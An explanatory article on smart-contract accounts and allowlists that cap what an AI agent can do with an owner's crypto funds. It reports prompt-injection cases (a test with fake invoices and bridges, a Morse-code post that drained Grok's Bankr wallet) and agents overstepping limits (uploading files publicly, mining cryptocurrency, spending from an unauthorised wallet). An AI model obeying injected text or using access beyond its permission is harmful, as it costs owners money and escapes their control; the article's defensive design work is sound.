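# Smart-contract accounts that limit what an AI agent can do with a user's money

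## Accounts, keys and agents on a blockchain

A smart-contract agent account is a program on a blockchain that holds the money of a person or organisation (the owner) and lets an AI agent pay or trade with it only within limits the owner has set. The agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that chooses and submits actions without anyone approving each one. The limits govern whom the agent may pay, where it may trade, how much it may spend, how large a position it may hold and when it must stop. They are needed because blockchains handle keys and payments quite differently from banks.

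### Keys and transactions

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, adding transactions in batches called blocks. Ethereum is the best-known blockchain that also runs programs, and several other networks, including Base, follow its design. An ordinary Ethereum account consists of a public address and a private key, a very large secret number from which the address is derived. To make a payment, the account holder's software creates a transaction containing the recipient, the amount, any further data, a fee, and a running count that prevents anyone from submitting the same transaction twice. The software then computes a signature from the transaction and the key. Every computer on the network can check the signature without seeing the key. If the signature is valid and the account can cover the amount and the fee, the transaction goes through.

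An ordinary account can't enforce a daily limit or a list of approved payees, so whoever has the key can take everything in the account, including assets that arrive later. The owner can't replace the key either, because the address is tied to it. If the key leaks, the owner has to move the funds to a new address before the thief does. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, describes the power to sign as a bearer asset. Like a banknote, it works for whoever holds it, and no one can restrict or cancel it the way a web service can with a password.

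The payment is also final. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer, but a blockchain has no central authority that can, so a victim must hope that the recipient returns the money or that the police can help.

### Contracts, tokens and trades

A smart contract is a program stored at its own address on the blockchain. Anyone may call its functions by sending a transaction to that address, and every computer on the network runs the same code on the same data and gets the same result. If a condition in the code fails, the contract can revert, which undoes everything the call had done, though the sender still pays the fee. A contract runs only when a transaction reaches it, so it cannot start a sale at a set time by itself.

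Apart from ether, Ethereum's own currency, the assets on the network are mostly entries in such programs. A token contract keeps a table of addresses and balances, and its transfer function lowers one balance and raises another. A wallet "holds" a token when this table lists a balance for its address. USDC is a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a steady price. The company Circle issues it and undertakes to redeem each unit for one US dollar. Circle can also block an address from sending or receiving USDC. This is only a partial exception to the finality described above, because blocking an address does not send its tokens back.

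People exchange one token for another on a decentralised exchange, which is itself a set of contracts. In the most common design, the trader deals with a pool of two tokens, and the contract sets the price by keeping the product of their quantities constant. Suppose a pool holds 1,000,000 USDC and 400 wrapped ether (ether in the form of a token, one for one), so the quoted price is 2,500 USDC. A trader gives the exchange's contract a token approval to draw 10,000 USDC, then pays in that sum. The pool must now keep 400 × 1,000,000 / 1,010,000 = 396.04 wrapped ether, and the trader receives the other 3.96, at an average price of 2,525 USDC before fees. The 1% difference between the expected price and the price obtained is called slippage. It grows with the size of the trade relative to the pool, so a large holding of a thinly traded token can be worth far less than its quoted price suggests.

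### How a request passes through a smart-contract account

When a user keeps money in a smart-contract account, the USDC table records the balance under the contract's address. That address has no private key, so the only way to move the funds is to call the contract and meet the conditions in its code. The code can accept several keys and give them different permissions, so that the owner's key can do everything and the agent's key only a few things.

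ERC-4337, an Ethereum standard whose shared contract went live in March 2023, gives smart-contract accounts a common way to receive requests. Suppose an agent needs to pay a supplier 120 USDC. Its software fills in a user operation, a record containing the account's address, a running count, the requested action (here, a call to the USDC contract's transfer function), and limits on the fee. The software then signs the record with the agent key. The signature also covers the blockchain's ID, so nobody can replay the request on another network.

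The software sends the user operation to a bundler, a server that gathers requests from many accounts. The bundler simulates each account's checks and drops the requests that fail. It then packs the rest into one ordinary transaction, signs it, pays its fee, and sends it to the EntryPoint, a single contract that all the accounts share. The EntryPoint calls each account's validation code, which identifies the key that signed, accepts or rejects the request, and covers the fee unless a third party has agreed to pay it. The code can also return a start and an end time, outside which the request is void. This is how a session key, an agent key with a time limit, expires.

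The EntryPoint begins the second round, execution, only after every account in the bundle has accepted its request. It then passes each account the action from that request. The agent's account calls the USDC contract, which transfers 120 USDC to the supplier. If the action fails, its effects are undone, but the account still owes the fee.

The division into two rounds affects when a limit can be checked. Validation code can check the recipient and the amount, because both are written in the request. A check on the price a trade obtained must wait until execution, partly because the trade has not happened yet and partly because bundlers bar validation code from reading most data outside the account. Without that rule, one change in a market could invalidate a thousand requests at once and leave the bundler to pay for them.

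EIP-7702, part of Ethereum's May 2025 upgrade, lets the holder of an ordinary account add programmable rules without moving the funds, by attaching a contract's code to the existing address. The original private key keeps its full power over the account, so an agent must never have it.

ERC-7579 sets a common interface for modular accounts. Owners assemble these accounts from separately written parts, such as validators that check signatures and hooks that run before and after each action. The common interface lets an owner add a spending limit written by one developer to an account written by another, and remove it later, without replacing the account.

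### Why a language model should not hold the full key

The simplest reason is that language models make mistakes, and not always the same ones. Algithami points out that their output can vary between runs on identical input, while the blockchain carries out whatever it receives exactly and irreversibly. Even an innocent request leaves room for error. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to deposit all their USDC on a trading platform. The agent must choose the right chain, the right contract approvals and a service to move the money between chains. The paper draws its list of failures from 108 live operations by a working wallet agent, and concludes that simply giving such an agent signing tools "reliably produces money-burning failure modes".

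The text a model reads can also mislead it. The model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's web page as the same kind of text, with nothing that reliably distinguishes them. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions where the model will read them, and the model follows them as if they came from its owner.

Newer models resist this better, though not reliably. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, each operated a wallet through ten tasks, six of which contained an injection. Both ignored an invoice with a false payment address and an advertisement for a fake trading pool. Both proposed depositing money in a fake bridge planted in the documentation (a bridge moves assets between blockchains). Haiku, by its own report, also tried to obey a fraudulent token giveaway and a request to sign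 over ownership, until a safety filter in its software stopped it. That makes four bad outcomes in twelve attempts, a tiny sample. The researchers had also told the models that the chain was a research testbed, which may have made them more careful than in ordinary use. An allowlist, which refuses any destination not on it, stopped the deposit into the fake bridge, but two language models acting as judges approved a scripted version of the same deposit.

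Finally, an agent may understand its task but pursue it by means the owner would not have chosen. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) collect several such incidents in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. In one, an OpenAI agent in training uploaded a workbook to a public file-hosting site because its collaborators could not open the local copy, although the task called for local files. In another, an Alibaba agent diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, which had nothing to do with its task. Neither agent held a wallet, which would have given it a more direct way to spend money on a shortcut.

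### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent named Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 on Solana, a blockchain designed differently from Ethereum. Pash, writing as pashpashpash, describes what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent could buy and sell tokens, send them to anyone and post on X, and Pash told it to do as it liked. Strangers soon created a token named after it, LOBSTAR, and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token at a time and sending it to people who begged for money in its replies.

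Then a tool name longer than 200 characters crashed the agent's session. Pash started a new one and had the agent read its old conversations. This restored its habits but not its knowledge that it already owned many tokens. A man asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, checked its balance only after the purchase, mistook all 52 million tokens for what it had just bought, and sent them all.

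Pash puts the loss at about $450,000. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the recipient sold all the tokens within fifteen minutes for around $40,000, so Pash's figure probably overstates what he could have raised from a quick sale. The number of tokens sent was wrong by three orders of magnitude, and no attacker was involved.

A list of approved recipients would have blocked the transfer, but it would also have stopped the charitable gifts, which Pash enjoyed. A budget that caps what the agent may send fits better. A cap of 60,000 LOBSTAR per transfer, about $520 at the price Pash's figure implies, would have allowed every intended gift and blocked this transfer. ERC-4337 does not run on Solana, but programs there can also hold tokens and enforce such a cap. The cap would have had to cover LOBSTAR, because a budget in SOL alone would not have stopped a transfer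 of another token. Pash could also lose more than the $50,000 he had put in, since strangers had given the wallet tokens worth nine times that amount on paper.

### Grok and Bankrbot

The second loss was a theft. The service Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and its bot, Bankrbot, carries out trades and transfers on plain-language instructions. One of these accounts belonged to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Nobody at xAI administered the wallet, and Bankrbot could treat anything Grok's account posted to it as an order.

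According to the reconstruction in CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), someone posted a Morse code message to Grok on 4 May 2026. Grok decoded it in a public reply, which contained a clear instruction and Bankrbot's name. Bankrbot carried out the instruction and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, worth between $155,000 and $200,000. The original post is gone, so its exact wording is uncertain.

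The wallet seems to have been able to make such a transfer because it held a membership token. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found this token in the wallet, while BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that he sent it there as a gift. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) also records the gift, but qualifies it with "reportedly". If the attacker did send the token, a stranger was able to expand the agent's powers by giving it one.

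A recipient allowlist would have blocked the payment, because the attacker's address was new, provided that the gift could not also change the list. A budget would have limited the theft to its cap. Bankr's bot once had a different defence, code that made it ignore replies from Grok, but the developers left this out when they rewrote the agent. About 80% of the money was returned. Bankr announced this as a recovery, but a group of DRB holders told BeInCrypto that the thief offered to return the money only after they had identified him.

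Two weeks later an attacker got into 14 more Bankr wallets. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that the founder of the security firm SlowMist blamed prompt injection again, while one victim thought the attacker had obtained the private keys. The cause affects which defence works, because a thief who has the key can bypass the agent and any filter on its instructions. A contract would still apply its limits, since it checks every request signed with the agent's key, whoever is using it.

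Hua and colleagues test both losses against one rule, a list of approved payees with a cap on each payment. Checking the rule requires only the recipient and the amount, and the result is the same whether the agent was confused or tricked. Their system applies the rule afterwards, to records of what the agent did, and compensates the user from a deposit, while an agent account applies it before the money moves.

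### An account with 2,000 USDC

Take an owner, say a small business, with 10,000 USDC. It keeps 8,000 in an account of its own, under a key the agent never sees, and puts 2,000 into an agent account with these rules:

| Activity | Limit | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Paying bills | Two named suppliers only | Allowlist |
| Paying bills | 200 USDC a day for both together | Budget |
| Trading | USDC for wrapped ether and back, on one exchange | Allowlist |
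| Trading | At most 1,000 USDC worth of wrapped ether at a time | Position limit |
| Trading | Stops after a loss of 5% of the 2,000, that is, 100 USDC | Circuit breaker |

Payments to the suppliers do not count as trading losses. If they did, a single bill of 120 USDC would stop the trading.

Suppose the agent pays the first supplier 120 USDC in the morning. If it tries to pay the second supplier 90 USDC that afternoon, the contract will refuse because the day's total would reach 210, which is over the limit. A payment of 80 would be within the limit. The contract will also refuse to pay a false address on an invoice, whatever the amount. With ether at 2,500 USDC, the agent may hold up to 0.4 wrapped ether. If it buys that much and the price falls to 2,250, it has lost 100 USDC and must stop trading. The agent can't reach the 8,000 USDC at any point. However, if it pays the two suppliers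 a total of 200 USDC every day for goods nobody ordered, it will spend the other 2,000 in ten days without breaking a rule.

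## Separating ownership from permission to act

An agent that keeps to every rule can still waste the 2,000 USDC in that account, but it can't touch the other 8,000, because its key has no power over them. This property is isolation. An account isolates a sum of money from an agent key if no sequence of actions available to the key can

1. move the money outside the owner's rules,
2. change those rules, or
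3. remove the owner's ability to withdraw.

The definition covers sequences because two actions that look harmless separately can together allow a theft. Suppose a contract limits the agent's transfers to 200 USDC a day but has no rule about token approvals. The agent approves a stranger's address to draw 2,000 USDC. No money moves, so the day's total stays at zero. A minute later the stranger draws the 2,000 USDC with his own key, and the agent account can't block the transfer because the USDC contract checks only whether an approval exists. To establish isolation, a designer has to check what each permitted action lets other people do afterwards.

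An agent that can register even one new key without limits can use it to bypass the limits on its own key. An owner can also lose access to money without anyone profiting. For example, if an agent deposits the whole balance in a contract that locks it for a year, the owner can't use that money to pay bills during that time.

Whether money is isolated depends on which sum and which key are being considered. The business's 8,000 USDC is isolated regardless of the rules on the agent account, but the 2,000 USDC is isolated only if those rules have no gaps.

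### Hiding a key does not limit its use

Many wallet services protect keys by hiding them. One method keeps the key in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator can't read. The agent's software sends a transaction to the enclave and receives a signature, but the key never leaves. Another method, multi-party computation, divides the key into shares on several machines. The machines compute a signature together without assembling the key, so a thief who breaks into one of them gets only a share that is useless by itself.

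Both methods make a key hard to copy, but neither determines which requests should be signed. If the business put the full key to its 10,000 USDC in an enclave, and a false invoice persuaded the agent to request a transfer of 10,000, the enclave would sign. The theft from Grok's wallet also required no stolen key. An enclave can issue an attestation, a signed statement identifying the program it runs, which shows the owner that the right program has the key but not whether it is signing the right payments. Splitting a key, according to *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026), "does not establish who is legally authorized to cause the signature". The paper proposes that the machines with the shares first confirm that a separate authority has approved the exact transaction.

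Some services narrow the permission to sign. In the Coinbase wallets that AWS describes, the user chooses which wallets the agent may sign for and when the permission ends. A service can also run a program inside the enclave that checks each request against the owner's rules. This limits the agent, but the owner must trust whoever runs the service. Kim (2026) objects to such arrangements for that reason in *ERC-8199*, a draft Ethereum standard for agent accounts.

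The owner's key should still be hidden from the agent, because an agent may use any key it can reach. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that an OpenAI research model paid fees from a test-network wallet it had no permission to use. For the agent's own key, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) agrees with the draft standard and recommends placing hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even when the software directing the agent misbehaves. Three designs do this in different ways.

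### A separate account with a small balance

In the simplest version, the agent gets its own wallet with a small budget. The documentation for the Avalanche blockchain describes a second wallet whose encrypted key is stored in the user's browser. The user transfers in $0.75 by default and $5 at most. The agent can spend this money on anything, and so can a thief who obtains the key, but neither can access the main wallet.

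Kim replaces the second wallet with a contract, the sandbox, in which the owner and the agent have unequal rights. For the business it would work as follows:

1. The business creates a sandbox that names its main account as owner, and transfers 2,000 USDC to it.
2. It registers the agent key with a start time, an end time and, if it wishes, a list of checkers. These are separate contracts that contain further rules.
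3. The agent signs a list of calls, such as a payment to a supplier. Anyone may submit the signed list to the blockchain.
4. The sandbox verifies the signature and the time. The checkers examine the calls before they run and again afterwards.
5. Through a function reserved for the owner, the business can withdraw the money or make any other call from the sandbox. It can also remove the agent key.

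The main account has full rights over the sandbox, and the sandbox has none over the main account. To preserve this, Kim recommends funding the sandbox by transfer rather than by token approval. An approval would let the sandbox draw on the main account. If the business approved it to draw 10,000 USDC, an agent in control of the sandbox could take all 10,000. Approvals are convenient because the money stays in the main account until the agent needs it, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, lists them among the established ways of delegating spending.

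Without checkers, the agent can send the 2,000 USDC to anyone during its time window, but the other 8,000 stays safe. The main attraction of a separate account is that its balance limits the loss even from an attack the owner didn't foresee. Kim argues that a restricted key on a shared account is safe only with a strict allowlist, which also restricts what the agent can do, and that a sandbox avoids this problem. That is true for the money outside the sandbox. For the money inside, Kim also recommends that checkers work from a list of what the agent may do, so an owner who wants to protect the 2,000 still has to write an allowlist, though a mistake in it can lose no more than that amount.

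The draft standard does not guarantee that an owner can withdraw. Kim recommends that the owner's withdrawal function always stay open, but a developer could delay or block withdrawals and still follow the standard. An owner therefore has to check the code of the particular sandbox.

Automatic refills can also defeat the limit. Suppose the business's software restores the sandbox's balance to 2,000 USDC every night. A thief with an unrestricted agent key can empty the sandbox after each refill. After four refills, the main account is empty too, although the sandbox never held more than 2,000 USDC. Gifts can also raise the balance, as happened with Lobstar Wilde's wallet.

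### A restricted key on the main account

The owner can instead leave all 10,000 USDC in one account and register a second key with narrower powers. Starknet Agentic's *Agent Account* describes a contract that allows this on Starknet, where every account is a smart contract. The owner registers the second key, called a session key, with a policy of five fields: a start time, an end time, one permitted contract, one token whose spending is counted, and the most the key can spend of that token in 24 hours.

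An owner's signature consists of two numbers, while a session key's has three, starting with its public key, so the account can distinguish them and look up the right policy. For a session key, the account checks the time, the contract and the spending limit, makes the call, and adds the amount to the key's running total. Only the owner can call the function that cancels all session keys at once.

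For the business, a policy might permit calls to the USDC contract, track USDC spending, cap it at 200 USDC a day and expire after seven days. The agent could then spend at most 1,400 USDC. But the policy has no field for recipients, so the agent could send all of it to strangers. Another check would be needed to enforce the rule about two named suppliers.

Everything in the main account now depends on the policy, and a policy can permit more than it appears to. In Starknet Agentic's format, a zero in the contract field lets the key call any contract. The documentation's example has a zero there and a limit of 1,000 STRK, Starknet's token. Because a policy counts only one token, the limit as described would not apply to USDC in the same account, and the key could transfer all the USDC.

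Older approvals can also let an agent exceed its spending limit, in a way that is harder to see. The account counts calls that transfer a token or approve someone to draw it. Suppose the owner once approved an exchange to draw 5,000 USDC, and now gives the agent a session key for that exchange with a limit of 200 USDC a day. The agent asks the exchange to buy ether, and the exchange draws 5,000 USDC under the old approval. The agent's counted total stays at zero because it made no transfer or new approval. If the exchange lets the caller choose who receives the purchase, the agent could even send the ether to a stranger. A new, separate account would have no old approvals for the agent to use.

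A restricted key must also be unable to loosen its own policy. Starknet Agentic lets only the owner register keys. To enforce such a rule, an account must check which key signed the request as well as which address is making the call. On many smart-contract accounts, administrative functions accept calls only from the account itself, so a session key that may call any contract could otherwise make the account call its own registration function.

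Giza, a service whose agents move users' deposits between lending markets, uses restricted keys. Giza's *What are Smart Accounts?* explains that each user deposits money in a smart-contract account, which gives session keys to a wallet Giza controls. With these keys, the wallet can call only approved functions on approved contracts, up to a maximum amount per transaction, and the user can revoke the keys at any time. Users deposit only what they want Giza to manage, so they also get the protection of a separate account.

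Giza says it never has custody of the funds, but that depends on whether it restricts who can receive them. Its approved functions include transfers, and its listed limits cover contracts, functions and amounts but not recipients. Unless Giza restricts recipients in some other way, a thief with its session key could send a user's tokens to any address, up to the maximum amount each time.

### An operator role that cannot withdraw

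A contract can also prevent the agent from paying strangers by giving it no function that could do so. For example, a vault might have three functions: buy ether, sell ether and withdraw. The agent, as operator, can call only the buy and sell functions, and neither lets it specify a recipient. Whatever the agent buys goes into the vault, and only the owner can withdraw.

Conventional exchanges have long offered a similar separation. Kraken's *API keys* advises customers not to give withdrawal rights to a key that only places orders. Kraken holds its customers' money and enforces this restriction on its own servers, whereas Hyperliquid and dYdX, two exchanges that run on their own blockchains, build the restriction into the rules of those blockchains.

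On Hyperliquid, the owner's master account approves an additional key, which the exchange calls an agent wallet although it holds no money. According to Chainstack's *Hyperliquid user signed actions*, this key can place and cancel orders and change leverage (the size of a position relative to the money behind it), but it can't transfer funds, withdraw them or approve other agents. Privy's *Hyperliquid guide* confirms that only the master wallet can sign a withdrawal. Hyperliquid's own reference, *Exchange endpoint*, adds that an agent key can still move assets between parts of one account, for example from ordinary trading to futures, but the destination address must be the same as the source.

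According to the same reference, an agent key may stake HYPE, Hyperliquid's own token, to help secure the network. Tokens leaving staking wait in a queue for seven days. A misled agent could therefore spend the account's USDC on HYPE and stake all of it. The money would still belong to the owner, who couldn't withdraw it for a week and would bear any fall in HYPE's price meanwhile. By the definition above, that is a temporary failure of isolation, even though the key can't withdraw money. Hyperliquid doesn't state in the reference who must sign a deposit into a vault, which is a pooled trading fund, so an owner should test that before relying on the key's limits.

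Owners can set these keys to expire after up to 180 days, and approving a new key under an existing name cancels the old one. Hyperliquid's *Nonces and API wallets* warns owners not to approve a cancelled key again. The exchange may by then have deleted its record of the key's past requests, which would let someone resubmit an old signed order.

dYdX lets the owner define the agent's role more finely. According to dYdX's *Permissioned Keys*, the owner attaches tests called authenticators to an account. They can check which key signed, what type of message it signed, which subaccount the message concerns and which market. The owner combines the tests with AllOf, which requires every one to succeed, or AnyOf, which requires only one. In an example from dYdX, AllOf joins a trader's key to the message type for placing an order. AnyOf, taken at its definition, would accept the trader's signature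 on any message, including a withdrawal. The code of dYdX's own client, in *trading key utils*, gives a new trading key permission to place and cancel orders on a single subaccount.

An agent whose key can't withdraw money can still lose it by trading. dYdX says its permissions can't limit position size, order size or leverage. Suppose the business deposits 1,000 USDC on an exchange and the agent uses ten times leverage to open a 10,000 USDC position. A 10% fall in the price would wipe out the deposit, though the exchange would normally close the position a little before that. A thief with the key can also move value out without a withdrawal by selling the account's assets to himself at a low price.

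*Hyperliquid agent wallets*, a guide from the wallet company Dynamic, describes how owners can use two kinds of key. Multi-party computation protects the master key, which can withdraw funds. Each trading program gets its own key, which can only trade and holds no funds.

### The designs compared

Suppose the business wants an agent to pay bills, with a budget of 200 USDC a day and a key that lasts seven days. It could use a separate account containing 2,000 USDC or a restricted key on the main account, which holds 10,000 USDC. An operator role that can only trade cannot pay bills, so the last column is for a trading agent instead. In that example, the business deposits 1,000 USDC on an exchange for the agent and sets no further limits.

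| | Separate account | Restricted key | Operator role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most it can lose in seven days if the rules work | 1,400 USDC | 1,400 USDC | 1,000 USDC, through bad trades |
| Most it can lose if a rule has a gap | 2,000 USDC | 10,000 USDC | 1,000 USDC |
| Money set aside for the agent | 2,000 USDC | None | 1,000 USDC |
| Topping up | Owner transfers more | Unnecessary | Owner deposits more |

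The separate account and the restricted key work equally well while the rules work. If the owner has made a mistake, the separate account limits the loss to its balance, but that balance sits idle until the agent spends it. If the agent usually pays 50 USDC a day, 2,000 USDC covers forty days of bills, and the business can't use that money for wages without withdrawing it. A smaller balance reduces both the idle money and the possible loss, but the owner has to top it up more often. With 400 USDC, two days of spending at the full budget would empty the account.

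The trade-off becomes greater when one owner runs several agents. Three separate accounts with 2,000 USDC each would tie up 6,000 of the business's 10,000, and one agent could run out while the other two had money to spare, but a fault in one agent could cost at most 2,000. Kim also allows several agents to share a sandbox. This saves money, but a single faulty agent can then spend the whole balance and leave the others unable to pay.

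Three restricted keys can share the main account's balance, but their spending limits add up. In the Starknet design, each session key has its own limit, so three keys with limits of 200 USDC a day can together spend 600 a day, or 4,200 a week. If the owner thinks of 200 as the daily limit for the whole account, the contract won't enforce that limit.

If two agents trade futures from one account, they share collateral, so a loss by one can use up the money that supports the other's positions. Subaccounts keep the balances apart, and dYdX's authenticators can confine a key to one of them. Hyperliquid allows four agent keys per account and two more for each subaccount. It recommends a different key for each subaccount, giving as its reason that this avoids clashes between the counters that number their requests. But it also says an approved key can sign for the master account or any of its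 subaccounts. Separate keys may therefore prevent accidental interference but not stop a dishonest agent from trading on another agent's subaccount. Separate master accounts avoid this risk, though each needs its own deposit.

### Why the agent must not have the owner's key

All three designs assume that the agent lacks the owner's key. Hauser (2026), in *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement*, explains why this assumption is indispensable, although his subject is lending. A borrower would like to keep collateral in his own account, while the lender wants to be able to seize it if its value falls too far. Lending services usually resolve this by taking custody of the collateral. Hauser asks whether a restriction could bind assets that remain under the borrower's key. His argument runs as follows:

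1. Such a restriction would have to meet four requirements. The owner keeps the key and needs nobody else's signature; the assets can move only as the restriction allows; the owner can't remove the restriction alone; and anyone may trigger enforcement once a public condition, such as a fall in price, is met.
2. On some ledgers, whoever holds the controlling key can always authorise a transaction that weakens any restriction in force. Hauser calls this key sovereignty.
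3. On such a ledger the owner can get round the restriction alone, which violates the requirement that he can't.
4. Therefore no ledger with key sovereignty can meet all four requirements.
5. Ordinary Ethereum accounts, ERC-4337 accounts with a single controlling key and EIP-7702 accounts all have key sovereignty for standard assets.
6. Therefore none of these accounts can enforce such a restriction on the holder of its key.

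The step from key sovereignty to impossibility is nearly a restatement, and its proof takes three sentences. The claim about the three kinds of account is more substantive. With an ordinary account, a token contract checks only whether the account made the request, not whether another contract records a restriction. An ERC-4337 account can reject requests, but whoever holds the controlling key can replace the code that rejects them. With EIP-7702, the network installs new code without running the account's existing code, so the existing code cannot block the change.

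The claim about ERC-4337 is the most open to challenge. Hauser points out that the owner can create a new account under the same key, but this does not move tokens out of the old one. His argument therefore depends on the key's power to change the old account's rules. A contract could have permanent code and a single key that can only pay two named suppliers. It would lack key sovereignty, because the key couldn't weaken that rule. Hauser's result does not cover such a contract, since he limits the claim to accounts whose authority reduces to the key. Few owners would want one, though, because the money would be permanently stuck if both suppliers closed their accounts.

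How well an account's limits protect the user's money depends on which key the agent holds. Suppose the business gives its agent the owner's key to the 2,000 USDC account. If an attacker persuades the agent to send him everything, the allowlist blocks the transfer. But the agent can then sign a change to the allowlist and try again, or use the owner's withdrawal function, which has no allowlist. Adding more rules would not help, because the same key can remove them. A compulsory delay before rule changes take effect would help only if someone with another key noticed the change in time and could stop it.

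Unlike the owner, an agent with only a restricted key does not have full control of the account. Hauser writes that standards for delegation leave his result unchanged. He is right that they cannot restrain an owner, but they can restrain an agent. Although the owner's power to override every rule ruins the arrangement for a lender, the owner of an agent account needs that power in order to withdraw.

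Some designs do restrict the main key. An account can require a second signature from someone other than the owner, but the owner then gives up sole control. Hauser's solution uses a ledger of private notes, and the owner must prove that no restriction is in force before spending one. It depends on a registry contract that nobody can alter. With ether at $2,500, he estimates that creating one restriction costs $35 to $700 on Ethereum, depending on congestion, and about 35 cents on a cheaper network such as Base.

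Requiring several keys protects an account only if different parties hold them. Suppose any two of three keys give full control of the business's main account, and the business stores two of them on the server where the agent runs. If the agent finds both, it can do anything with the account that the owner can.

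## Allowlists and what a permission really allows

Once the agent can't use the owner's key, how much of the user's money it can lose depends on what its own key may do. Owners usually set this with an allowlist, a list of permitted contracts, functions, assets, recipients or markets. The account refuses everything else. A list of forbidden addresses would be much weaker, because a thief can create a new address for free.

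The business in the earlier example wants its agent to pay two suppliers in USDC and to trade between USDC and wrapped ether on one exchange. The owner has to express these permissions as checks on addresses and numbers, because a contract works only with those.

### What a contract can check in a call

Each action the agent requests is a call with three parts: the address of the contract to call, an amount of ether to send (often zero), and the call data. The first four bytes of the call data, known as the selector, identify the function. The arguments follow, usually in blocks of 32 bytes. To pay a supplier 120 USDC, the account calls the USDC contract with the selector for "transfer", then the supplier's address, then the number 120,000,000, because the contract records amounts in millionths of a USDC.

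| Level | What the account compares with its list | Entry for the business |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The address it is about to call | The USDC contract and the exchange |
| Function | The selector | "Transfer" on the USDC contract, "swap" on the exchange |
| Argument | The bytes at a given place after the selector | Depends on the function |
| Asset | For a payment, the token contract; for a trade, the arguments that name the two tokens | USDC for payments, USDC and wrapped ether for trades |
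| Recipient | For a payment, the first argument of "transfer"; for a trade, the argument that names who gets the purchase | The two suppliers for payments, the agent account itself for trades |
| Market | The argument that names the pool, or the pool's own address if each pool is a separate contract | One pool of USDC and wrapped ether |

A list of allowed contracts limits which contracts the account can call, but not necessarily whom it can pay. When the account pays a supplier in USDC, it calls the USDC contract, and the supplier's address is only an argument to that call. An owner who allows calls to the USDC contract with no further rule therefore lets the agent pay anyone, as with the Starknet session key described above. Listing only the suppliers' addresses instead would block every USDC payment, because the USDC contract would not be on the list.

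The wallet company MetaMask publishes a small contract for each kind of check. According to MetaMask's *Caveats reference*, one holds a list of addresses the agent may call and another holds a list of selectors. A third takes a position in the call data and the bytes that must appear there. To restrict payments to one supplier, the owner gives the supplier's address and the position just after the selector. MetaMask recommends this method only for arguments of fixed length. It calls the method "tedious and error-prone" for text or lists, because the call data holds only a pointer to where such an argument begins.

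Zodiac Roles, a module for the widely used smart-contract account Safe, decodes the arguments first and then tests them. Gnosis Guild's *Zodiac Roles Modifier* explains the set-up: the owner creates a role, assigns it to an address such as the agent's, adds the contracts it may call, and chooses functions and conditions for each contract. The conditions form a tree, in which "and" and "or" can join simpler tests. Gnosis Guild's *Conditions* gives the example of an agent that may trade only wrapped ether and the stablecoin DAI on the exchange Balancer. The module checks a proposed trade as follows:

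1. It decodes the call data after the selector into separate arguments.
2. The pool's ID must match that of one pool of wrapped ether and DAI.
3. The token sold must be wrapped ether or DAI, and so must the token bought.
4. The address that pays and the address that receives the purchase must both be the Safe's own.

If any test fails, the Safe does not make the trade. The last test stops the agent from sending what it buys to a stranger. None of the tests in the example checks the price, so the agent could still trade at a bad price in the permitted pool.

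### Approvals, permits and Permit2

The owner can grant the token approval that an exchange needs, or let the agent call "approve" with the exchange as the only permitted spender. Either way, the exchange can draw tokens up to the approved amount and send them to any address until someone revokes the approval.

Several newer kinds of permission need only a signed message, which another party can submit to the blockchain later. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, University of Notre Dame, 2026) analyzes what each kind lets its holder do.

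An EIP-2612 permit is a signed message that creates an ordinary approval when anyone submits it to the token contract. Its deadline applies only to submitting the message, and the resulting approval doesn't expire. With ERC-3009, the signer authorizes a single transfer with a fixed amount, recipient and time window, and the token contract carries it out at most once. USDC supports both standards.

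Permit2 is a shared contract written by the exchange company Uniswap. A user approves Permit2 once for each token, sometimes for an unlimited amount, and Permit2 then moves that token when someone presents another signature from the user. One type of signature allows a single transfer before a deadline and lets the spender choose the recipient. An application can add a "witness", which is extra signed data such as the intended recipient's address. This restricts the spender only if the spender is a contract whose code pays the address in the witness. Another type of signature gives the spender an allowance that expires.

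Signed permissions can also bypass an allowlist that applies only to calls. Some token contracts, including USDC's, accept a permit from a smart-contract account if the account's code confirms the signature. If the business's account confirms anything signed with the agent key, a misled agent could sign a permit and a stranger could submit it to the USDC contract. The allowlist would not stop this because the account never makes a call. The account's code should therefore reject permissions signed with the agent key or apply the same limits to their contents.

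### Delegations and caveats

A delegation is a signed permission that lets another party make the account carry out calls. McPeck, Finlay and colleagues (2024), in *ERC-7710*, propose a common way to use one. With MetaMask's contracts, it works like this:

1. The owner signs a delegation that names the agent and lists caveats, the conditions the agent must meet.
2. The agent sends the delegation, together with the call it wants, to a shared contract called the delegation manager.
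3. The manager verifies the signature and passes the request to an enforcer for each caveat. An enforcer is a contract that checks one kind of condition.
4. If the request passes, the account makes the call.
5. The enforcers can check again afterwards. If one of them rejects the result, the blockchain undoes the whole transaction.

Without caveats, the agent could make the account do anything. ERC-7710 standardises the request to the manager but lets each manager's developer choose the format of the conditions. McPeck and colleagues warn that a developer's software might misinterpret the conditions, and recommend security audits.

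Every caveat in a delegation must pass, so the owner can't allow payments to either of the two suppliers by adding one caveat that requires the first supplier's address and another that requires the second's in the same position. No payment could satisfy both. The owner could sign a separate delegation for each supplier, but their daily caps would then add up, as the limits of separate session keys do. In Zodiac Roles, an "or" condition can list both suppliers, and payments to either can count towards one shared cap.

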